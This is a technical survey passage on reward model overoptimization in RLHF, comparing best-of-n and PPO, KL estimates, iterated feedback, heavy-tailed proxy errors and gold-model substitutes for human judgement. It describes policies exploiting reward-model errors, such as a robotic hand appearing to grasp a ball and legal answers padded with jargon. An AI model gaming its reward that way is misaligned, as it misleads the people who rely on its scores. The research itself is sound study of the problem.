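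Sampling settings can matter more. Coste and colleagues list a top-p of 0.9 for generating responses, so the model chooses each token only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together have at least 90% of the probability. The best-of-n formula measures distance from this truncated model. Truncation can add up to −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, per token, so a 100-token response could be as much as 10.5 nats further from the full model. PPO training used a top-p of 1, so the two methods didn't start from quite the same reference policy.

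### Measuring KL for PPO

For PPO, the obvious estimate of the KL divergence is the average of L = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses from the optimized policy. It is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, which the true KL can't be. Coste and colleagues instead averaged L²/2, an estimate they took from a blog post by John Schulman.

When the optimized policy has hardly moved from the reference policy, the average of L is nearly equal to the average of L²/2. Here L is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy, and averages are taken under the optimized policy. The average of e^−L is 1, because the optimized policy's probabilities cancel and leave the sum of the reference probabilities. For small L, e^−L is approximately 1 − L + L²/2, so the averages of L and L²/2 must be about the same.

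At larger distances the estimate is too high. If L is normally distributed across responses and its average is K, the requirement that e^−L averages 1 sets the variance to 2K. The average of L²/2 is then

K + K²/2.

The table shows this calculation and the sum when the estimate is applied separately to each of 100 tokens that contribute equally.

| True KL (nats) | Estimate from whole responses | Estimate summed over 100 tokens |
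|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 10.5 |
| 16.3 | 149 | 17.6 |
| 41 | 882 | 49 |

Coste and colleagues don't say whether the log-ratio L covers a whole response or a single token. They cut off most of their PPO plots at a reported KL of 150. If L covers whole responses, that point is at about 16 nats. It can't be above 17.3 nats under any distribution, because the average of L² is at least the square of the average of L, and it reaches 17.3 only if every response has that log-ratio. If the estimate is a sum over tokens, 150 could be about 120 nats for responses of 256 tokens, the longest they allowed.

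The whole-response estimate would also change the shape of the curve, because at a large KL it grows with the square of the true value. Its square root is then roughly proportional to KL instead of √KL. Fitting the 2022 formula for PPO to such a plot would test a different relationship from the original study's, although Gao and colleagues don't state how they estimated PPO's KL either.

This limits which coefficients researchers could compare across papers. For best-of-n, they could compare the ratio β/α, which doesn't depend on the units of the gold score. For PPO, they couldn't compare even α/β until both studies specified how they estimate KL. If one study's d is always twice another's, its α/β is higher by log 2, or about 0.69, even if the policies are identical.

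### Does PPO need more KL than best-of-n?

The open Pythia experiments agree with the original finding that PPO reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, but they can't show how large the difference is. Best-of-n stopped at a KL of 8.4 nats, and most PPO plots stop at 150. PPO went about twice as far as best-of-n if the PPO figure comes from whole responses, but it may have gone about 14 times as far if the figure comes from tokens. Coste and colleagues warn in a caption that the two KL scales differ because the algorithms are different and KL is calculated differently for each.

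Other evidence supports this. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* cites studies in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues that used T5 models.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect PPO to do no better than best-of-n. If proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL of K nats can gain at most √(2K), which is 4.1 at 8.4 nats. Best-of-12,500 gains about 3.9 at that KL, so PPO could beat it by at most about 5% but could do much worse.

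PPO can do worse because some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting either score. For example, a policy might come to prefer one of two equally good phrasings. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-chosen change can also alter behavior a lot while raising KL only slightly. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

That warning applies even to algorithms that don't train the policy. One alternative to best-of-n keeps sampling until a response's proxy score exceeds a fixed threshold. If 20% of responses exceed it, the chosen response beats a random one 90% of the time, at a KL of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Best-of-9 has the same win rate at a KL of 1.3 nats.

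These results concern the proxy score, so they don't determine which method has the higher gold score. PPO had the higher peak in the 2022 study, so a developer who cares only about the final policy may reasonably prefer it. No open study seems to have compared the two methods' peaks with a shared KL estimate.

### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

In the 2022 study, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each, and the gold score at any given KL stayed about the same. Stronger penalties only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner. They also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores without improving the policy.

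A penalty can still improve the final gold score if training would otherwise continue past the peak. Suppose the proxy score equals d, so a policy with penalty λ maximizes d − λd² and stops at d = 1/(2λ). The table combines this stopping point with the PPO formula and the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.35. Training ends at 150 nats if the policy hasn't stopped by then.

| Penalty λ | KL where the policy stops (nats) | Final gold score |
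|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1.94 |
| 0.078 | 41 | 2.24 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.70 |

Every policy in the table is on the same curve. A penalty of 0.078 raises the final score by almost half compared with no penalty, but a developer could get the same policy by stopping an unpenalized run at 41 nats. A penalty improves the frontier only if it gives a higher gold score at the same KL.

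Coste and colleagues' sweep of KL penalties with open models is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping. For a single proxy, the penalty of 0.2 that prevented the decline also lowered the final gold score, as in the bottom row of the table, where the policy stops before the peak. But Coste and colleagues compare penalties by the gold score after a fixed number of PPO steps. They also plot gold scores against KL for each penalty, but don't say whether the curves coincide.

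Even overlapping curves would need some care if the KL estimate uses whole responses, because the estimate then depends on the spread of the log-ratios as well as their average. For example, if a policy has a true KL of 10 nats and every response has a log-ratio of 10, the estimate is 50. If half the responses have a log-ratio of 0 and half have 20, the true KL is still 10 but the estimate is 100. A penalty that changed only this spread would move the curve sideways, which could look like a better or worse frontier even though nothing else had changed.

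Later comparisons don't resolve the question either, because they don't match policies by KL. Eisenstein and colleagues report scores for each penalty in their T5 experiments, and Wang and colleagues compare the size of the final decline under looser and tighter penalties.

Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of KL, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they didn't know why. A rerun with different PPO settings could therefore find a different effect without contradicting the original.

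A direct test would be to run PPO with several KL penalties and with none, measure KL the same way in every run, and fit both one common curve and a separate curve for each penalty setting. If the separate curves predicted held-out gold scores no better than the common one, the penalty would only affect where along the curve a run stops.

### Does fresh feedback help as much as predicted?

The 2022 prediction that k rounds of PPO with fresh reward models add βd log k to the gold score rests on two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances add up. It has an implausible consequence if each round continues to its own peak. With k rounds, the predicted gold score is highest at

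d* = k · exp(α/β − 1),

which is k times the distance of the one-round peak. Its height, βd*, is also k times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.35, one round gains 2.24 at 41 nats, and four rounds would gain 9.0 at about 660 nats. The fourth round would help as much as the first.

The closest open test is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which ran four rounds of RLHF with Pythia models. It used a policy with 410 million parameters and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and a new proxy trained on the labels. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.0001, too small to have much effect. Most settings had eight random seeds.

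Gold scores improved with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third. This contradicts the simple picture of equal gains from each round, but it doesn't test the formula. Wolf and colleagues didn't fit α or β, compare different numbers of rounds at the same total distance, or say how they estimated KL.

Their most reliable method also differs from the one in the prediction. It restarted the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model in every round, so the KL distances didn't accumulate, and it trained the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. The improvement came from a better proxy, which probably means that α or β changed, contrary to the first assumption.

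Part of that improvement may come from having more data. The proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons in the first round and 4,000 in the last, which crosses the threshold of about 2,000 seen in the 2022 study. But Wolf and colleagues also tried training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, and this still did much better than the first round, so fresh responses seem to help even without more data. The study didn't test a proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons collected all at once from the starting policy, which would have shown how much of the remaining improvement is due to quantity.

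Continuing each round from the previous round's policy, as the prediction requires, worked badly. In one set of runs, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that so much optimization had made the policy's responses too uniform for further training to change them much. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steadier improvement, but the seeds that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

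This is a harsh test of the prediction, because 6,000 steps took many policies well past their peak gold score. Under the formula, a round contributes nothing if it continues until its gold score has fallen back to where it began, and it does harm if it runs longer. Stopping each round near its peak might have given the next one a much better start.

The runs that continue from the previous policy could also test whether distances, measured as the square root of KL, add across rounds. Suppose each of four rounds ends 41 nats of KL from the policy it started with. If the distances add, the final policy is about 660 nats from the original. If the rounds change unrelated features of the text, the KL values add instead, and the total is 164 nats. Wolf and colleagues report that KL builds up across rounds but don't compare the increase with either rule.

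The proxy could also be wrong about the high-scoring responses that PPO was likely to produce next, even when the average proxy and gold scores were close. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In each round, the mismatch first fell and then grew again at high KL, most quickly in the first round.

### When a limit on KL is not enough

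A small KL guarantees that a policy is still close to the reference policy on average, but it doesn't always prevent a large error in the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction is simple:

1. Choose a very high proxy score t.
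2. Make the policy give responses that score above t with probability c/t. Otherwise it behaves like the reference policy.
3. The average proxy score rises by roughly c or more, because the rare responses each score at least t.
4. The KL is approximately (c/t) · log [(c/t) / P], where P is the chance that the reference policy scores above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution P falls slowly enough for this to approach zero as t grows.

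For example, suppose P = 1/t² and the target is an increase of 10. With t = 1,000, the policy must produce a high-scoring response 1% of the time, which requires a KL of 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it must produce one only once in 100,000 responses, and the KL falls to 0.00015 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require at least 50 nats.

Almost all the responses are unchanged, so if the gold scores are light-tailed, the average gold score hardly improves even though the average proxy score rises hugely. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy needn't be worse than the reference policy. A KL penalty can't rule out such policies because they incur almost no penalty.

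A fixed cap on KL has a similar weakness. A policy could raise its proxy score by writing better responses, by exploiting errors more often, or by finding more extreme errors. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, more extreme errors take little extra KL, so the policy may use its limited KL on them instead of on better responses. Kwa and colleagues think the gold score would probably end near its starting value, but they support this with a toy model, not a proof.

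The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that PPO will find them. The researchers think it more likely that, with an ordinary penalty, both the proxy score and the KL will become large. Limiting the range of the reward would remove the problem, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail.

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't seem close to this case. As well as sampling text, the researchers searched directly for token sequences that the Starling reward model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a Llama chat model's responses, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher. Selecting high-scoring responses would raise the average far more at the same KL.

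Light tails alone do not guarantee a good result, because the proxy's errors must also be independent of quality. If the Pythia proxies are light-tailed too, their falling gold scores suggest that their errors depend on the kind of response.

The size of the proxy's errors matters for best-of-n too, even when every score is bounded. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the regret in this case, which is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that best-of-n produces with an imperfect proxy. The paper measures the proxy's error with an average that can give large errors exponentially more weight. This average ranges from the ordinary mean squared error under the reference policy to a measure that depends only on the largest error. A proxy can therefore have a low mean squared error and still be badly wrong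 about a rare response that best-of-n will eventually find.

Aminian and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random but favors those with higher proxy scores. The chance of picking a response is proportional to e^(br), where r is its proxy score and b sets how strongly the score counts. If three responses score 1, 2 and 6, ordinary best-of-n always picks the third. With b = 0.2, the softer method picks it 55% of the time, so an error in its score does less damage, but a response that really is excellent also loses some of its advantage. They report that softening reduces overoptimization particularly when the proxy is poor.

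KL alone gives a weak guarantee in this setting. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a standard inequality limits the gain over the reference policy to R_max · √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the two policies. This limit holds even for a policy that optimizes the true reward directly. At 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches with only 19 samples, the limit equals R_max, which no gain could exceed anyway.

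## Does a gold reward model stand in for human judgement?

A gold reward model reproduces the general shape of human-judged curves, since the few experiments with human labels also found that optimization eventually stops helping. But there is little evidence that the two kinds of curve peak at the same point. None of the human-label experiments seems to have fitted the coefficients α or β, so nobody knows how much these would change if human labels replaced the gold model's scores.

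### What the gold model leaves out

Ordinary training on human labels can go wrong because the proxy fails to predict the labels or because the labels fail to reflect what people want. The gold setup measures only the first failure, and Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A proxy could predict those human labels perfectly, so the proxy–gold gap would be zero even though the hand never held the ball.

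The same problem occurs in milder forms with text. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that crowdworkers preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time. The crowdworkers even rated a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model slightly above ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

Gao and colleagues also warn that their results might not transfer to real labels because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. For the curves to transfer, a proxy has to fail at imitating the gold model in roughly the way it would fail at imitating people, but the gold model doesn't have to agree with people about every response.

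*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an argument for expecting a gold reward model to stand in for human judgement. If human judgement is like a very large reward model, then a small proxy that imitates a large gold model is a scaled-down version of a large proxy that imitates people. But people are not just a bigger network of the same kind. The proxy and the gold model both start as language models trained on large amounts of text, so they may extrapolate to strange responses in similar ways, while people may judge those responses quite differently.

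### How different are the judges from the proxies?

| Study | Gold judge | Largest proxy | Size ratio | Same model family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | InstructGPT reward model, 6B | 3B | 2 | Yes |
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | 1.3B | 5 | No |
| Aouad and colleagues | Llama Nemotron reward model, 70B | 4B | 18 | No |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Qwen3 judge, 32B | 14B | 2 | Yes |
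| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 | No separate proxy | – | No |

Researchers often justify their choice of gold model by its size. Wolf and colleagues, for example, defend AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter model as a substitute for human labelers because it is much larger than their proxies. A large size ratio makes it less likely that the proxy can copy everything the gold model has learned, but the two can still share errors that come from similar pretraining data. By these standards, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model is the best of the open gold models, since it is much larger than its proxies and comes from another family. Aouad and colleagues still list tests with human preferences as future work.

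Errors that the proxy and gold models share make the measured gap smaller than the true gap. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, when quality and noise both have a variance of 1, responses with a proxy score of 2 have an average quality of 1, so the true gap is 1. If half of the noise variance comes from errors that the gold model also makes, the gold model gives those responses an average score of 1.5, and the measured gap is 0.5.

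The coefficients change too. With a large n, the best-of-n α would be 1 if people judged the responses, but about 1.22 if this gold model judged them and its scores were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If β is 0.2 in both cases, the score peaks at 9.4 nats under the gold model and at 6.25 nats under human judgement. A developer who stopped at the gold model's peak would lose about 5% of the best possible gain under human judgement, which is tolerable. The loss would be larger if the shared errors were concentrated in unusual text, because the gold model would then also underestimate β.

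Some gold models have been tested against human preferences. Nguyen and colleagues report 75.2% agreement with held-out preference data for their gold model, which they built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3 judge agreed with 79% of held-out labels, but these came from Reddit votes on stories rather than from people who compared pairs of stories directly. Neither figure is bad given how often people disagree with each other. But both measure agreement on ordinary responses, while a gold model in these experiments has to judge responses that an optimizer has selected.

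A reward model is probably less accurate on responses that have been optimized against a reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) was 74% accurate on comparisons that came mostly from the early models, 70% on responses already selected by a preference model, and 67% on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the drop occurs because better responses are also harder for people to tell apart.

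### What happens when researchers change the judge?

Few studies have scored the same policies with two different gold models. In the T5 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, win rates declined more when PaLM 2 was the judge than when a larger T5 model was, as would be expected if the larger T5 model shared errors with the T5 reward models used in training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares Qwen3 proxies trained to answer directly with proxies trained to reason first. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet policies trained against the direct-answer proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter models, the rating peaked at 961 Elo points with the direct-answer proxy and at 803 with the reasoning proxy, where it then fell to 501. On the standard Elo scale, that drop means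 the gold judge would prefer the policy at its peak to the final one about 85% of the time.

The direct-answer proxies may be harder to exploit, but they may also share the gold judge's errors on unusual stories, which would make policies trained against them look better than they are. Like them, the gold judge is a Qwen3 model that answers directly and had the same kind of supervised training. The reasoning proxies' higher accuracy doesn't rule out shared errors, because it was measured on ordinary human-written stories. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive overall, so the ranking could still depend on the choice of gold model.

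No study seems to have fitted α and β to the same policies under two gold models. Doing this for best-of-n would take little compute, since the second model would only have to score existing responses.

### Human labels in AlpacaFarm

The most direct comparison between human and simulated labels comes from Dubois and colleagues. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and sampled pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. They then labeled the pairs in three ways:

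- Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test chose the better response.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model with different prompts, chose the better response. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels.
- GPT-4 chose the better response using a single fixed prompt, with no flipped labels.

They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n responses. The source of each set of labels also judged the resulting policies, so people judged the policies trained on human labels. As the proxy score increased, the win rate rose and then fell with the human labels and the noisy simulated labels, but it didn't fall with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt.

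Performance also peaked at a similar point with human and simulated labels, after 40 to 80 steps of 390-step PPO runs. This is encouraging for simulation, but the researchers tuned the KL penalty separately, choosing 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. A developer who reused the simulated setting with human labels would have applied a penalty ten times weaker than the tuned one.

The plots have the proxy score rather than the KL on the horizontal axis, so they can't be used to fit the 2022 formula for PPO. For best-of-n, a rough estimate is possible because n determines the KL. The best human win rate for best-of-n was 51%, at n = 16, and at n = 1,024 it was 50.7%. If the gains at these two points are equal, the formula puts the peak halfway between them in d, the square root of the KL. The peak is then at about 3.6 nats, and β/α is about 0.26. But each win rate has a standard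 error of nearly two percentage points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which allows a peak anywhere from about 2 to 9 nats. The human data therefore show that best-of-n stopped helping, but give only a very rough estimate of the KL at which it stopped.

A better measurement would be affordable. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for 805 human comparisons, or about 30 cents each. At that price, 2,500 comparisons at each of ten points on a curve would cost about $7,500 and give standard errors of one percentage point.

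AlpacaFarm's human experiment is also relevant to later studies that use its 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. That model learned from human labels and appears to be the same kind of reward model that PPO overoptimized in the experiment, where people judged the outputs. Its scores become unreliable when a policy optimizes against it directly. Policies in the later studies optimize against smaller proxies, which is less risky, but a policy could still exploit errors that the proxy inherited from the gold model.

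### Is the difference just noise?

Dubois and colleagues suspected that human labels cause overoptimization partly because they are inconsistent. They measured inconsistency by how often one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others:

| Labels | Disagreement with the majority | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 43% | Yes |
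| 13 simulated annotators, none flipped | 26% | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, none flipped | 10% | No |

In an appendix, they tested the sources of inconsistency separately under best-of-n. Flipped labels accounted for most of the decline, and varying the annotators added a little. When they flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, the decline appeared at 25% and was worse at 35%.

However, as with the InstructGPT labelers, 25% is probably more noise than the human labels contain. If every pair is equally hard and each annotation has the same chance of being in the minority, a chance of about 20% gives the 26% disagreement in the third row. Flipping a quarter of those labels raises the disagreement to 43%, the measured value. Matching the human figure of 35% would require flipping only about 12% of the labels, which is below the 17.5% that produced no visible decline.

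Realistic levels of random noise therefore may not be enough to explain the decline with human labels. Consistent biases, such as the preference for length, could account for some of it, since a proxy can easily learn to exaggerate them. The simulated annotators had about the same preference for length (64%), which might explain why adding noise to them reproduced the human result so well.

Clean labels produced no decline here but did in the 2022 study, which is also a little odd. Best-of-1,024 reaches only 5.9 nats, so a peak beyond that would explain the best-of-n results, but not why PPO also showed no decline with the single GPT-4 prompt. One possible explanation is that the GPT-4 labels were so consistent that the proxy could imitate them very accurately, and the same GPT-4 prompt was the judge.

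The simulation with more realistic noise was the best one for studying overoptimization but a poor source of training labels. When crowdworkers judged the results, a policy trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the 44% for the starting policy. A policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%.

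### Two preference models trained on human labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a different substitute for human judges. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. Both models were trained directly on human judgements, whereas a gold model labels the other model's training data.

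"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" split its preference data in half and trained a preference model on each half, one for training policies and the other for scoring them. It used seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model, and in another each policy trained against one of its own size. The training and scoring models agreed early in training, but in the main example their scores separated after about 150,000 training samples, with the scoring model giving lower scores. Larger preference models were more robust, which agrees with the later GPT-3 results on proxy size. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter scoring model.

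This design detects errors that depend on which comparisons a model was trained on, but not errors it would learn from either half of the data or errors that come from pretraining. The researchers call the tests inconclusive because both models might fail in the same way.

The study's roughly linear relationship between reward and √KL has a similar limitation, because the study measures reward with preference model scores, not human ratings. The researchers explained the straight line by saying that a small change to a policy changes its average reward and √KL in proportion. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward. Aouad and colleagues later proved a limit proportional to √KL, though only for normally distributed rewards.

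Crowdworkers did compare some of the policies directly. The policies' Elo ratings improved a lot during training but didn't match the preference models' predictions, and the researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to responses unlike the training data. They also trained two policies against different preference models, each built from about 44,000 comparisons. One model's data came from the early models, and the other's was an even mixture that included responses from later, more optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second model. This supports the gold-model finding that fresh comparisons help, and here the benefit can't come from having more data.

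### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 is less likely than a small gold model to have the same errors as a Pythia or Llama proxy. It also agrees with people on individual comparisons about as often as they agree with each other. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 with one prompt matched the majority of three crowdworkers 68% of the time, while another crowdworker matched that majority 66% of the time.

These comparisons used responses from the starting policy, so they don't show whether GPT-4 and people still agree after heavy optimization. Across 11 models and training methods, the simulated and human win rates gave almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.98). But the human win rates ranged from 6.5% to about 70%, while finding the peak of a curve requires telling apart policies that differ by a few points. Two judges can agree on the broad ranking and still disagree about which of those policies is better.

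Language model judges are also biased. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators favored the first response shown and responses from the judge's own model. Randomizing the order removes the position bias on average. The bias toward the judge's own model matters less when no policy in the comparison comes from the judge's family.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o to compare checkpoints from the same training run with each other, then converts the win rates into Elo ratings. Elo ratings suit the 2022 formulas better than raw win rates do because they are rescaled log-odds.

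### Problems with checkable answers

In mathematics and other subjects with known answers, researchers can check responses against the correct answer, a test that shares no errors with the proxy. The results so far are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell while the reward from a group of language model judges kept increasing.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found that legal reasoning declined early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step reinforcement learning run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a pool of 320 questions, the fully trained model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four that it had missed. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy did not rise across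 the three early checkpoints, though it could have risen briefly before step 15.

The reported KL at step 45 is about 0.007 nats, which can't be the divergence for whole answers if the drop in accuracy is real. A KL of K can change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(K/2), which is 6 percentage points at step 45 and 2 at step 15. Accuracy could therefore have fallen by at most 8 points between the two checkpoints, but it fell by 17. The KL figure is probably an average per token, which would make it about 1.5 nats for a 200-token answer.

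*LEDOM* (2025) found that accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems kept improving as the number of candidate solutions grew to 64. It scored the solutions with a language model that reads text backwards, so a solution gets a high score if the original question can be reconstructed from it. This is weak evidence about ordinary reward models because the scores didn't come from preference training. The search was also fairly light. Best-of-64 reaches a KL of only 3.2 nats, though LEDOM's may differ because its search selects partial solutions.

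The results of these three studies don't appear to fit the 2022 formulas, and accuracy may require a different formula. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, another policy can solve it every time at a KL of log(1/p) from the reference. That is 1.4 nats if the reference policy solves the problem a quarter of the time, and 3.0 nats if it solves it 5% of the time. Moving further from the reference policy can't improve accuracy on that problem, however good the proxy is. A normally distributed gold score has no such ceiling, so accuracy could peak at a much lower KL than a gold score, even with an equally reliable proxy.
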